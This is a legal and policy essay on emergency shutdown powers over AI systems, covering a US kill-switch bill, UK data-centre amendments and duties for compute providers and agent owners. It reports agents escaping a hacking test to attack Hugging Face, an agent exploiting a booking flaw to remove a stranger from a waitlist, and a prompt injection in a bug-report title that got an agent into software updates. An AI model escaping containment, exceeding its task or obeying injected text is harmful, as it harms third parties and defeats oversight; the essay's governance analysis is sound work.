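American agencies have no power designed for stopping an AI system, so in June 2026 the government used export controls. Three days after Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had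 similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

### The American Kill Switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced as H.R. 9917 in July 2026, would give a dedicated shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

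The bill covers only very large AI businesses. To be covered, a firm must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one. It must also sell or provide access to that technology through a hosted service or a programming interface and, together with its affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

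Each covered firm would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

CISA would also have to consider a graduated approach, in which a firm might slow the system, disable one capability or move users to an older version before shutting anything down. Firms would have 15 days to report a "covered incident".

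The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The others, which require no minimum harm, are sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of the system's capabilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. A rogue agent that emptied a single bank account could therefore trigger an order. It is less clear whether a hijacked agent that did the same could, because the intruder intended its goal and the bill leaves open whether an intruder counts as the operator.

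Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count, so firms aren't punished for deliberately provoking bad behaviour in a laboratory. But the exception could cause an argument over the most serious incident so far, a real break-in that began during a structured test. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out onto the internet during an internal test of their hacking skills, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

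An order would have to be proportionate. The firm would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then verify. The firm would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The firm could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Penalties would be up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

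To act against malware, the FBI must get a judge's approval before it accesses anyone's computer. Under the bill, a judge would become involved only afterwards, which is faster but makes a mistaken order more likely to take effect. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and provides no specific compensation for mistaken ones.

Firms that only rent out computers fall outside the bill, because a cloud company whose customer runs an agent doesn't provide the AI system to anyone or earn its revenue from it. If the same company also hosts a large model and sells access to it, the bill could cover that service, but not the machines that customers use for their own software. The bill also wouldn't let the Secretary order a computer's owner to switch it off when an agent runs entirely on that machine, using an open-weight model.

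CISA could narrow this gap, since the bill requires it to update the definition of a covered firm every year and to consider how developers distribute their models. But a court probably would not let CISA extend the definition to owners who rent out computers. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Britain's proposals to shut down data centres

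Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, proposed an amendment called *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. Its eleven supporters included Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent.

To use the power, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines this as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The power would apply whether the AI acted autonomously or a person was using it, so nobody would have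 to work out during an emergency whether the cause was a rogue agent, a hijacked agent or ordinary misuse.

Data centre operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime, and officials who suspected a breach could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems. The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days. If officials had stepped in directly, the affected operator or provider could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

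| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop | Large firms that provide access to costly AI systems | Operators of data centres used for AI |
| What triggers an order | A listed incident that has already occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that a failure involving AI poses a catastrophic risk |
| Court involvement | Review afterwards | Relief afterwards if officials intervene directly |
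| Compensation | No specific provision | The High Court may order it in those cases |
| Restarting | No conditions | Incident report and preventive measures first |

Sobel's amendment was to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025), which updates the security duties of companies that run essential networks. The bill left the Commons on 16 June 2026 without the amendment. It does contain a separate power for ministers to give directions in the interests of national security, which Valerie Vaz MP mentions in her summary of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A minister might try to use that power against an AI system in a data centre, but it doesn't include the exercises or the conditions for reopening that Sobel proposed.

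Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in the House of Lords, proposing powers over both AI systems and data centres. Supporters called them a "vital safety net", Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The British cloud company Civo, which could have had to comply, also welcomed the proposal. Its chief executive, Mark Boost, told ITPro that emergency powers were necessary but would still leave Britain dependent on foreign technology (*An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*).

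The government rejected the proposal in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available or was under development elsewhere. The bill was then in Grand Committee, where peers don't hold votes and an amendment cannot pass if anyone opposes it.

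This is a good objection to a national switch for a model that people can use from anywhere. It is less convincing when an agent is running in a British data centre, because shutting that machine down would at least stop that copy, and could protect British hospitals or power companies while other countries decided what to do. But the agent might move abroad first, and the government's argument would then apply.

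Ministers instead proposed a milder amendment on 19 October. It was intended to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The bill had not become law at that point, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the plan for implementing it already stretched into 2029.

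### Stopping too much

A shutdown can hurt people who have nothing to do with the danger. In June 2011, FBI agents looking for one suspect's equipment took three racks of servers belonging to the hosting company DigitalOne from a data centre in Virginia. The raid disrupted several unrelated businesses that had rented space near the suspect, including the bookmarking services Pinboard and Instapaper.

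Court approval doesn't necessarily prevent a shutdown from harming innocent users. In 2014 a Nevada judge let Microsoft take control of 22 domain names belonging to No-IP, a company that gives home computers a fixed web address, because criminals were using some of those addresses to control malware. The judge had not heard No-IP's side before signing the order. Microsoft intended to block only the malicious addresses, but its servers could not handle the rest of the traffic, and by No-IP's count 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft returned the names within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

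The withdrawal of Fable had a similar cause. The government's order covered foreign nationals, but nobody had prepared a narrower stop, so all Anthropic could do at short notice was shut off access for everybody. Millions of people lost the tool for nearly three weeks. Anthropic restored access in stages and made Fable available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a filter against the method that had worried the government.

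Some systems are also dangerous to stop suddenly. Perez compares them to a chemical plant, where cutting the power to prevent an explosion can cause one. An agent that allocates electricity or schedules ambulances might be such a system. He imagines a rogue agent diverting power from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent would be right, but people would still have no running water until the plants recovered.

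### Stopping too late

Delay also does harm, and ordinary procedure can be very slow. Almost a year passed between Sekoia's takeover of the PlugX server and the first American warrant. That was tolerable because the botnet's controllers seemed to have abandoned it, but an agent can empty an account in minutes.

Sometimes officials would not know whom to order. In the OpenAI incident, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those days, a minister with every power in Sobel's amendment could not have known which machines to order shut down, so the victim's defences mattered more than anyone's authority to issue orders.

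An example with invented numbers shows the value of good information. Officials believe that an agent in a data centre will do €2 million of harm by tomorrow. They are 60% sure which account it is using, and suspending that account would cost its owner €50,000. Closing the whole data centre would certainly stop the agent but cost the other customers €5 million. Suspending the account has an expected cost of €850,000 (40% of €2 million, plus €50,000), so it is much the better choice even though it may fail. Closing the data centre becomes worthwhile only if the threatened harm exceeds about €12.4 million. If the provider's records made officials 95% sure of the account, that threshold would rise to €99 million.

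The calculation assumes that the agent is in only one place. If the agent has already copied itself to another country, closing the data centre costs the same but may achieve very little. The calculation also counts every customer's loss as money. Its result would change if a hospital relied on the data centre, and the officials ordering the closure might not know that one did.

### Making an emergency order safer

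Perez wants a public authority to be able to order a halt at the infrastructure level, including data centres, but he treats wrongful stops as seriously as failures to stop. One of the two layers of his proposals is meant to make sure that a stop works. Besides the duty to maintain the ability to stop, it includes an enforceable right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence on which a decision must rest. The AI company may otherwise be the only party that knows what happened, and the system itself may have altered the records.

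The other layer covers cases where a stop fails, arrives late or halts only part of the system. It includes backup channels, measures to contain and repair damage, and fallbacks that don't depend on AI. In the desalination example, the fallback would be stored water or another way of running the plants. He also wants the law to specify who may give the order, how the recipient verifies it, how those affected can contest it and when the system may resume. Verification deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a secure channel for shutting down data centres would be an attractive target. Anyone who broke into it could turn the centres off without using AI.

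Older safety laws divide emergency authority between officials and courts in different ways. Perez points out that an American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant and must leave it to the Labor Secretary to ask a court. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court is impracticable. A similar time limit would suit AI emergencies well, because officials could act within the hour and a shutdown would end automatically unless they persuaded a judge to extend it. But 60 days is far too long for a data centre running other people's work, and a few days would be more reasonable.

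Compensation would also improve these orders, provided that it reached the customers they harm. Sobel's amendment lets the High Court award it in some cases, but expressly gives a right to apply only to the operator or provider that officials acted against. Customers whose websites, payrolls or medical records became unavailable would have to rely on their contracts with the operator, many of which presumably exclude losses caused by government action. If the state paid for losses caused by an order broader than necessary, ministers would have a reason to check first whether suspending one account would be enough.

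## Duties of firms that rent out computing power

A firm that rents out computing power (a compute provider) can suspend a customer's account in minutes, which hurts far fewer people than closing a data centre. Its position seems similar to that of an ISP during the clean-up of the Mirai botnet, because it knows who pays for the service and can cut the customer off. However, nearly all of an ISP's infected customers were innocent, and few could change provider overnight. A compute provider's customer may be the victim of an intruder or the operator of a rogue agent, but may also be a criminal who will rent another machine within the hour.

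### What a compute provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what these firms know about their customers, based on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. It focuses mainly on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but most of what it describes applies to any rented machine.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
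|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of machine and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, though the work would probably run more slowly |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | Partly, at a similar price |
| The customer's code and data, including any model and its prompts | Normally not | There is nothing to falsify |

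If the bookkeeper moved her invoice-paying agent to a rented server, the provider would see her firm's account, a small machine running day and night, and encrypted traffic to a bank and to the developer's data centre. An intruder's agent emptying bank accounts from the same server could look almost the same.

The developer whose model the agent uses can see much more than the compute provider, because the prompts pass through the developer's own machines. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recount. Anthropic believed that the group worked for the Chinese state. But a developer may see only part of an attack. When attackers targeted Mexican government bodies and water utilities, they used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither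 company could see all of the prompts. If the agent uses an open-weight model on a rented machine, no developer sees the prompts, and the compute provider is the only firm that could notice an attack.

Providers could technically look inside many of the machines they rent out. They promise not to, except to keep the service running or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues consider routine access to customers' code and data unacceptable. Customers store medical records and trade secrets on these machines, and some compete with the provider. Foreign customers also worry about the provider's government. In 2022 the US government used foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

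Newer chips strengthen customers' confidentiality with "confidential computing", which keeps a customer's data in a protected part of the processor that even the provider cannot read. Lichtman and Posner were suspicious of firms that arrange their technology so as not to detect wrongdoing, but protecting a hospital's records is a good reason to do so. The same technology might let a customer prove one fact, such as which safety test it ran on a model, without revealing anything else. Engineers have not yet shown that such proofs work reliably in commercial use.

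A provider can recognise very large jobs even without inspecting their contents. A training run of 10^26 calculations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of 2023, would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, and the firm supplying the electricity would notice. However, an agent program that uses a model hosted elsewhere needs only a small, ordinary server, and a provider may rent out a million of those. The methods in *Governing Through the Cloud* are therefore much better suited to finding companies that train powerful models than to finding agents that misuse them.

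### Checking customers

The broadest plan for customer checks is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a draft rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 29 January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. If a country or person had a record of abuse, the Secretary of Commerce could have ordered providers to refuse or restrict the accounts concerned.

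The department wanted the rule because hackers rent American servers briefly, attack, and move to new ones before investigators can identify them. But the 21 responses to an earlier consultation had included serious doubts. Providers normally asked new customers for little more than an email address and a means of payment, so real checks would be expensive. Some respondents thought experienced attackers would evade the checks, and others thought honest foreign customers would switch to providers outside the United States.

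The rule never took effect. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting requirement, but not the older order behind its identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the department does not seem to have finalized it since.

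California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too, but only very large ones. The bill applied to models that needed more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million to train. When a customer bought enough computing power to train such a model, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a test based on size and cost would leave out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, places duties on developers but none on cluster operators.

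Heim and colleagues would also limit checks to customers with enough computing power for frontier AI. These customers are few, so providers could investigate each one as thoroughly as banks investigate their riskiest clients. A bank's investigation can include commissioning an intelligence report to find out who ultimately owns a company.

In 2026 the United States adopted one measure that forces some providers to find out more about their customers. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration introduced in its last days, and would replace it with rules it had not yet worked out. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that, once the department formally rescinded the rule, no American export control would appear to restrict renting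 out computing power. The government closed that gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that already serve them have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

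The threshold equals roughly 760 H100 chips, about an eightieth of the number in the training example. Operators above it have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to prevent companies from evading export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Whether the data centre needs a licence does not depend on what a customer's agents do.

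Of these measures, only the 2024 draft would have applied to someone renting a single small server, and only if that person was foreign. Extending identity checks to everyone would affect millions of harmless customers. It would probably do more to help investigators after an attack than to prevent one, because a name and a credit card reveal little about what a customer will do. If an intruder has taken over a customer's agent, the check would identify the customer rather than the intruder.

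### Keeping records

A duty to keep records is much easier to justify than inspections, because providers already collect most of these records for billing and fraud detection. Heim and colleagues rate this duty as highly feasible. They would let regulators see summary figures on request but keep detailed records confidential unless investigators needed them for a particular case.

The useful records for an agent are which account started the machine, when, and from what internet address. Exact times matter even more than they did for German ISPs, because customers can rent some machines by the second and the provider soon gives the same address to somebody else. SB 1047 would have made cluster operators record when and from what addresses large customers used their machines, and keep this with other records of their checks on those customers for seven years. The Commerce Department's draft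 would have required providers to keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. Neither became law, so American providers largely decide for themselves how long to keep such records.

A legislator could require firms to keep the basic records for a year or two at little cost. A list of every website a machine contacted would be more useful to investigators but much more intrusive, and European courts have been reluctant to allow blanket retention of that kind.

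### Acting on complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives hosting firms, which can include cloud companies, a reason to read complaints. A host is not liable for illegal material a customer stores with it unless the host knows about the material and fails to act quickly. Every host must provide a way to report illegal material and must alert the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens somebody's life or safety.

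This protection, known as a safe harbour, suits files better than agents. A host can compare a pirated film with the complaint about it, but an agent may consist of lawful software doing something unlawful. If a customer's agent attacked a bank, a court would have to decide whether the host "stores" the attack. If the court ruled that it does not, the host could lose the safe harbour, though the bank would still have to show that the host was liable under national law.

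American law is less clear about whether hosts must act against harmful agents and whether they are immune if they don't. A copyright statute offers hosts a similar bargain and requires a policy for cutting off repeat infringers, but it covers only copyright. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from lawsuits that treat them as the publisher of other people's content. A bank that sued a host for ignoring warnings about an agent's thefts would argue that its claim had nothing to do with publishing. The host might answer that, as in *Cox*, it only provided an ordinary service.

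Hosts do respond to good complaints, as Çetin's experiment with hijacked websites showed. In an earlier experiment, from 2012, Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore sent detailed reports about websites that were spreading malware. After 16 days, 62% of those sites were clean, compared with 45% of the sites they had not reported. Reports without details had almost no effect. However, most of the websites in Çetin's experiment belonged to victims, who would have welcomed the host's help. A customer who deliberately runs a harmful agent may deny everything or threaten to sue.

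Compute providers have financial reasons both to tolerate harmful agents and to stop them. They usually charge by use, so a busy agent brings in money whatever it is doing, whereas an ISP charged an infected household the same monthly fee as any other. But criminals often pay with stolen cards and leave the provider with the loss. Other networks may also block a provider's addresses if too many attacks come from them, much as they refused mail from the spamming ISP. A duty to answer detailed complaints within a fixed time would cost careful providers little and would mostly affect those that profit from ignoring complaints.

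### Detecting harmful agents

Complaints arrive only after somebody has noticed an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that governments should make detection a priority, because nobody can block an attacking agent, repair the damage or measure the problem without first recognising the agent. They expect agents to be harder to detect than botnets. The Mirai botnet's probes were all alike, but an agent can write new code for each target and imitate the legitimate agents around it.

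They propose several ways of gathering the missing information. Decoy systems would attract attacking agents and record how they behave. AI tools would sort through the growing number of alerts, and a common format would let companies report suspicious agents to one another. An international exchange would combine reports from cloud companies, developers and others, so that an attack spread over several firms could be recognized as one operation. Like the clearing houses for infected PCs, the exchange would achieve little if members didn't act on the reports. No government has yet adopted the plan, and no one has yet shown that its decoys can attract capable agents.

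A compute provider could also try to recognise agents by measuring how its hardware behaves. Heim and colleagues cite researchers who used only such measurements to sort AI jobs into ten model types with 95% accuracy. But the data came from standardised jobs, and telling a harmful agent from a useful one is harder than telling model types apart.

Even a detector of harmful agents that is right 95% of the time would not be accurate enough to search every machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider runs 100,000 jobs, 20 of which are harmful agents. The detector would find 19 of them but also raise about 5,000 false alarms. If the provider used it only on 60 jobs that had drawn complaints, including all 20 harmful ones, it would still find 19 but raise only two false alarms. Automatic detection is therefore far more useful for checking complaints than as the sole reason to suspend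 a customer.

European legislators have less freedom to impose duties on these firms, because the Digital Services Act forbids member states from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. A narrower duty, such as checking whether a customer's machine is involved in an attack that a victim has described, would be easier to reconcile with that ban.

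### Suspending a customer

Providers suspend accounts every day, usually for unpaid bills or breaches of their terms. Heim and colleagues call suspension highly feasible, but they say a provider can't cut off one model or agent without looking at the customer's code or data. If a company runs its payroll, its website and a rogue agent under one account, suspending the account stops all three. Suspending only the machine the agent runs on is more precise, provided that the agent has not started other machines.

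They would let providers begin with milder steps, such as slowing a machine down or reducing the customer's computing power while staff investigate. For an agent, the best first step is probably to cut the machine's network connection, which stops the agent from acting on other systems without deleting anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia introduced a system in September 2026 that confines each agent to a restricted environment and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine operates from separate hardware, which comes close to meeting Perez's requirement that an agent be unable to alter whatever is meant to stop it.

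SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to promptly shut down the resources a large customer was using for its models. Since the veto, no American law seems to require a compute provider to be able to stop a customer's agent, and neither does the EU's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act divides its duties among those who provide a model, those who build a system with it and those who use the system. A firm that only rents out hardware falls into none of these groups.

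A duty to suspend would need smaller-scale versions of the safeguards for emergency orders. The provider should give a reason and let the customer contest the suspension quickly. A provider that follows the procedure in good faith should not have to pay compensation if the suspicion proves wrong, because otherwise its lawyers would advise it to delay suspending. But if it ignores an obvious mistake, the customer should be able to claim compensation.

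### Preserving evidence

Suspension can destroy the best evidence if the provider deletes the rented machine. The agent's instructions and its record of what it has done may disappear, and an innocent operator may lose the only proof that an intruder was responsible. The provider can avoid this by copying the machine's disk and memory before shutting it down.

The law requires providers to preserve records mainly when officials ask. American investigators can make a provider keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request once. Since August 2026, judges and prosecutors in most EU countries have been able to send similar orders directly to providers in other member states. The provider must preserve the data for 60 days. If the authorities order it to hand data over, it normally has ten days to do so, or eight hours in an emergency.

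These powers work only if officials act in time. A customer can rent a machine, run an agent for 20 minutes and delete everything before the victim calls the police. It would help to extend the duty so that a provider that suspends a machine because of a credible complaint must keep a sealed copy of its contents for perhaps 30 days. Staff would not need to read the copy, and investigators would need a court order to open it.

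### Tying an agent to a responsible person

The account shows who rented the machine, but someone else may be operating the agent. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems outside the agents themselves, such as identity binding, which would help identify the operator. An *agent ID* would identify one running copy of an agent. It could include the identity of a responsible person or company, and certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent may use. Another part of the proposal would let people undo some of an agent's actions.

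Somebody can remove a label attached to an agent's messages, so a label alone isn't enough. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary might hold the identity information instead. A compute provider could plausibly fill this role, since it has already checked who pays. It could confirm to a bank that a known customer is running an agent without naming the customer.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting with infrastructure such as power and water systems, where agents would have to present verifiable IDs. Attackers are unlikely to register their own agents, but agents without an ID would then stand out. This works only once most honest agents carry an ID, and at present it is normal for an agent not to have one.

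Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why even a good register might fail. They imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model and deploy a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who was running the one that approved the connection.

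The authors separate two problems in identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity means connecting each action to a human being, roughly as know-your-customer checks do for bank payments. "Thick" identity means working out which of the many copies count as one agent with its own lasting goals. They think the law needs both because people will not be able to supervise every decision, so the law will have to influence the agents directly.

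Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable people own. An agent could sign contracts or spend the company's money only with the company's digital certificate, so every official action could be traced to the owners. Because agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, the authors expect the agents in charge to guard the certificate carefully and avoid lawsuits that would cost the company its assets. They also accept that too few people would create A-corps voluntarily, so the law would have to require them.

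Compute providers could enforce such a requirement by renting machines to agents only through a registered A-corp. That would help with agents that rent their own servers, but not with an agent on a stolen account, which already has computing power and doesn't need a certificate. The thick-identity part of the argument is also speculative, since it depends on agents having stable long-term goals and responding to incentives much as companies do.

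Thin identity is more urgent and more achievable, but even it requires new arrangements. Blycha and colleagues observe that existing protocols for agents can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. For the hypothetical household, the compute providers' records would at least have shown which accounts started the vanished agents. Investigators could have started with those accounts, though the records would not have settled who should pay.

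### Would quarantine work in a data centre?

The eight conditions that seemed to matter for quarantining households are a useful test of whether a compute provider can do what the ISP did.

| Condition | How a compute provider compares |
|---|---|
| Accurate reports that the firm can match to a customer | Matching is easier, because records link each machine to an account; judging whether an agent is harmful is harder |
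| A problem that the customer can remove | Often easier, since an administrator can delete a machine and rebuild it, but an intruder who still has the login can come back |
| A notice that somebody soon sees | Likely at a company with technical staff; unlikely on a forgotten account or one whose contact details an intruder has changed |
| A customer who needs the service | True of honest businesses; criminals can go elsewhere |
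| Release that is easy at first and harder after repeated failures | Feasible, if the customer confirms it through a channel the agent cannot use |
| Staff available whenever the firm cuts people off | Usual at large cloud companies, less so at small hosts |
| Essential services that keep working | Difficult, because the provider may not know that a machine belongs to a hospital |
| Checks for some weeks afterwards, with a comparison group | Feasible while the customer stays, but nobody seems to have published such a trial for agents |

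Quarantine looks more promising for a business whose agent an intruder has hijacked than it was for households with cameras. The provider knows which machine is affected, and the customer probably wants it back badly and employs someone who can repair it. But the business may lose a lot of money while it waits, so a wrongful quarantine does more harm.

Quarantine worked against Mirai because people wanted their internet back and had no reason to keep the infection. Those reasons don't apply to a customer who set the agent to work on purpose. A criminal customer wants the agent and doesn't care about the account, so suspending the account only interrupts the attack. The interruption may still be useful if it lasts long enough for a bank to block a payment.

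### Ways around the duties

Attackers can choose a careless provider. So-called bulletproof hosting firms attract criminals by promising to ignore complaints. Noroozian and other researchers studied the seized records of one such firm, MaxiDed, which police closed in 2018, and found that it got its servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. Its profit margins were so slim that even a small increase in costs might have ruined it. Duties on the legitimate companies could therefore make such businesses more expensive to run, even if they can't prevent every abuse.

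Countries can also compete for computing business by keeping their rules lax. Heim and colleagues worry that strict rules in one country would drive risky projects and ordinary business abroad, and they suggest an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. They also discuss a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. That might restrain companies that train frontier models, but agents that need only a cheap server could run almost anywhere. A few may not need a provider at all. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 that found AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

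Shell companies weaken customer checks. A criminal can register a company and rent machines through it, and a provider that checks only the company's documents will find nothing wrong. Asking who owns the company helps if the provider can verify the answer. Verification became harder in the United States in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a government register. Thorough checks are realistic for a customer that wants 60,000 chips, but not for one that wants a server at €5 a month.

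Checks on new customers don't stop intruders who use stolen accounts, since the real customer has already passed them. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud logins to run AI models, which could have cost an account's owner more than $46,000 a day. Stricter checks would make such logins more valuable to criminals. Compute providers are good at noticing sudden changes in use, as banks are with cards. A provider could require a second proof of identity before an account starts many machines, and set a spending limit that only the customer can raise. These measures would protect the customer as well as anyone the intruder's agents might harm.

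A large provider may rent 1,000 machines to a reseller in another country that rents them to hundreds of customers, but the provider's records list only the reseller. If the provider suspends the reseller's account, it disconnects all of those customers. To address this, the 2024 draft rule would have made American providers responsible for the checks that their foreign resellers carry out. A legislator could also require resellers to identify the user of a particular machine within a few hours of a complaint, and allow the provider to suspend that machine if the reseller doesn't.

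These duties cost more per customer at a small firm. Suppose that identity checks, secure records and staff to answer complaints at any hour cost €300,000 a year regardless of the firm's size. A provider with a million customers would pay 30 cents per customer, while one with 2,000 would pay €150, more than twice what a €5-a-month server brings in over a year. The Commerce Department promised to take a provider's size and risks into account, and it would have exempted firms with a good programme against abuse. But exempting small firms from every duty would attract attackers to them. It would be safer to excuse small providers from identity checks and automatic detection but still require them to keep basic records and respond to detailed complaints, perhaps through a shared abuse desk.

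## Duties of people and firms that run agents on their own machines

When an agent runs on a PC at home or a server in an office, no compute provider can suspend it or keep records of its activity. The owner may be the only person with access to the machine. The duties the law can fairly impose on owners depend a good deal on what they chose. Some start an agent and give it too much freedom, while others find that a stranger has installed one. Three incidents from 2026 and a laboratory experiment cover most of the possibilities.

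### A gym booking that went too far

An Australian whom ABC News called Andrew used OpenClaw, the open-source agent program, to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent was able to remove a stranger from the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put the stranger back, it said it couldn't.

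The evidence for this story is thin. It comes mainly from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers suspected him of exaggerating. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, took the story seriously enough to issue advice the next day, but that advice appears to be based on the ABC's report (ASD, 2026). The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April 2026 and identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse to do such things.

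If the story is accurate, Andrew had little reason to worry at first. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and booking a gym class would qualify. His second request is harder to excuse because, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent had already used a security flaw to book classes beyond the normal limit. A careful person who noticed this would have asked how it planned to move him up the list.

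ASD also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they could affect other users. Requiring the agent to ask before changing anyone else's booking would have protected the stranger. An ordinary permission check in the booking software would have done the same, and would have kept out human pranksters too. The software's maker was probably the cheapest cost avoider because it could fix the flaw once for every gym. Under Hand's formula, Andrew owed only modest care, since the likely harm was a lost place in a class. He would have owed far more if he had asked the agent to find him an earlier hospital appointment.

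### An agent that nobody chose to install

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that in early 2026 an attacker used Cline, an AI assistant for programmers, to install OpenClaw on thousands of machines, with full access to each and without the owners' consent. The attack began on 28 January, when the attacker sent Cline's developers what looked like a report of a performance problem. The report's title contained a prompt injection, an instruction meant for the AI tool that sorted such reports. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get OpenClaw into an official Cline update.

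The owners had chosen one AI tool, and its normal updates installed a second without any warning sign. A duty to prevent the installation would have made no difference for most of them, and it could do harm if it led people to put off updates. Cline was the party that could have changed the outcome, by keeping strangers' text away from any tool that could influence its releases.

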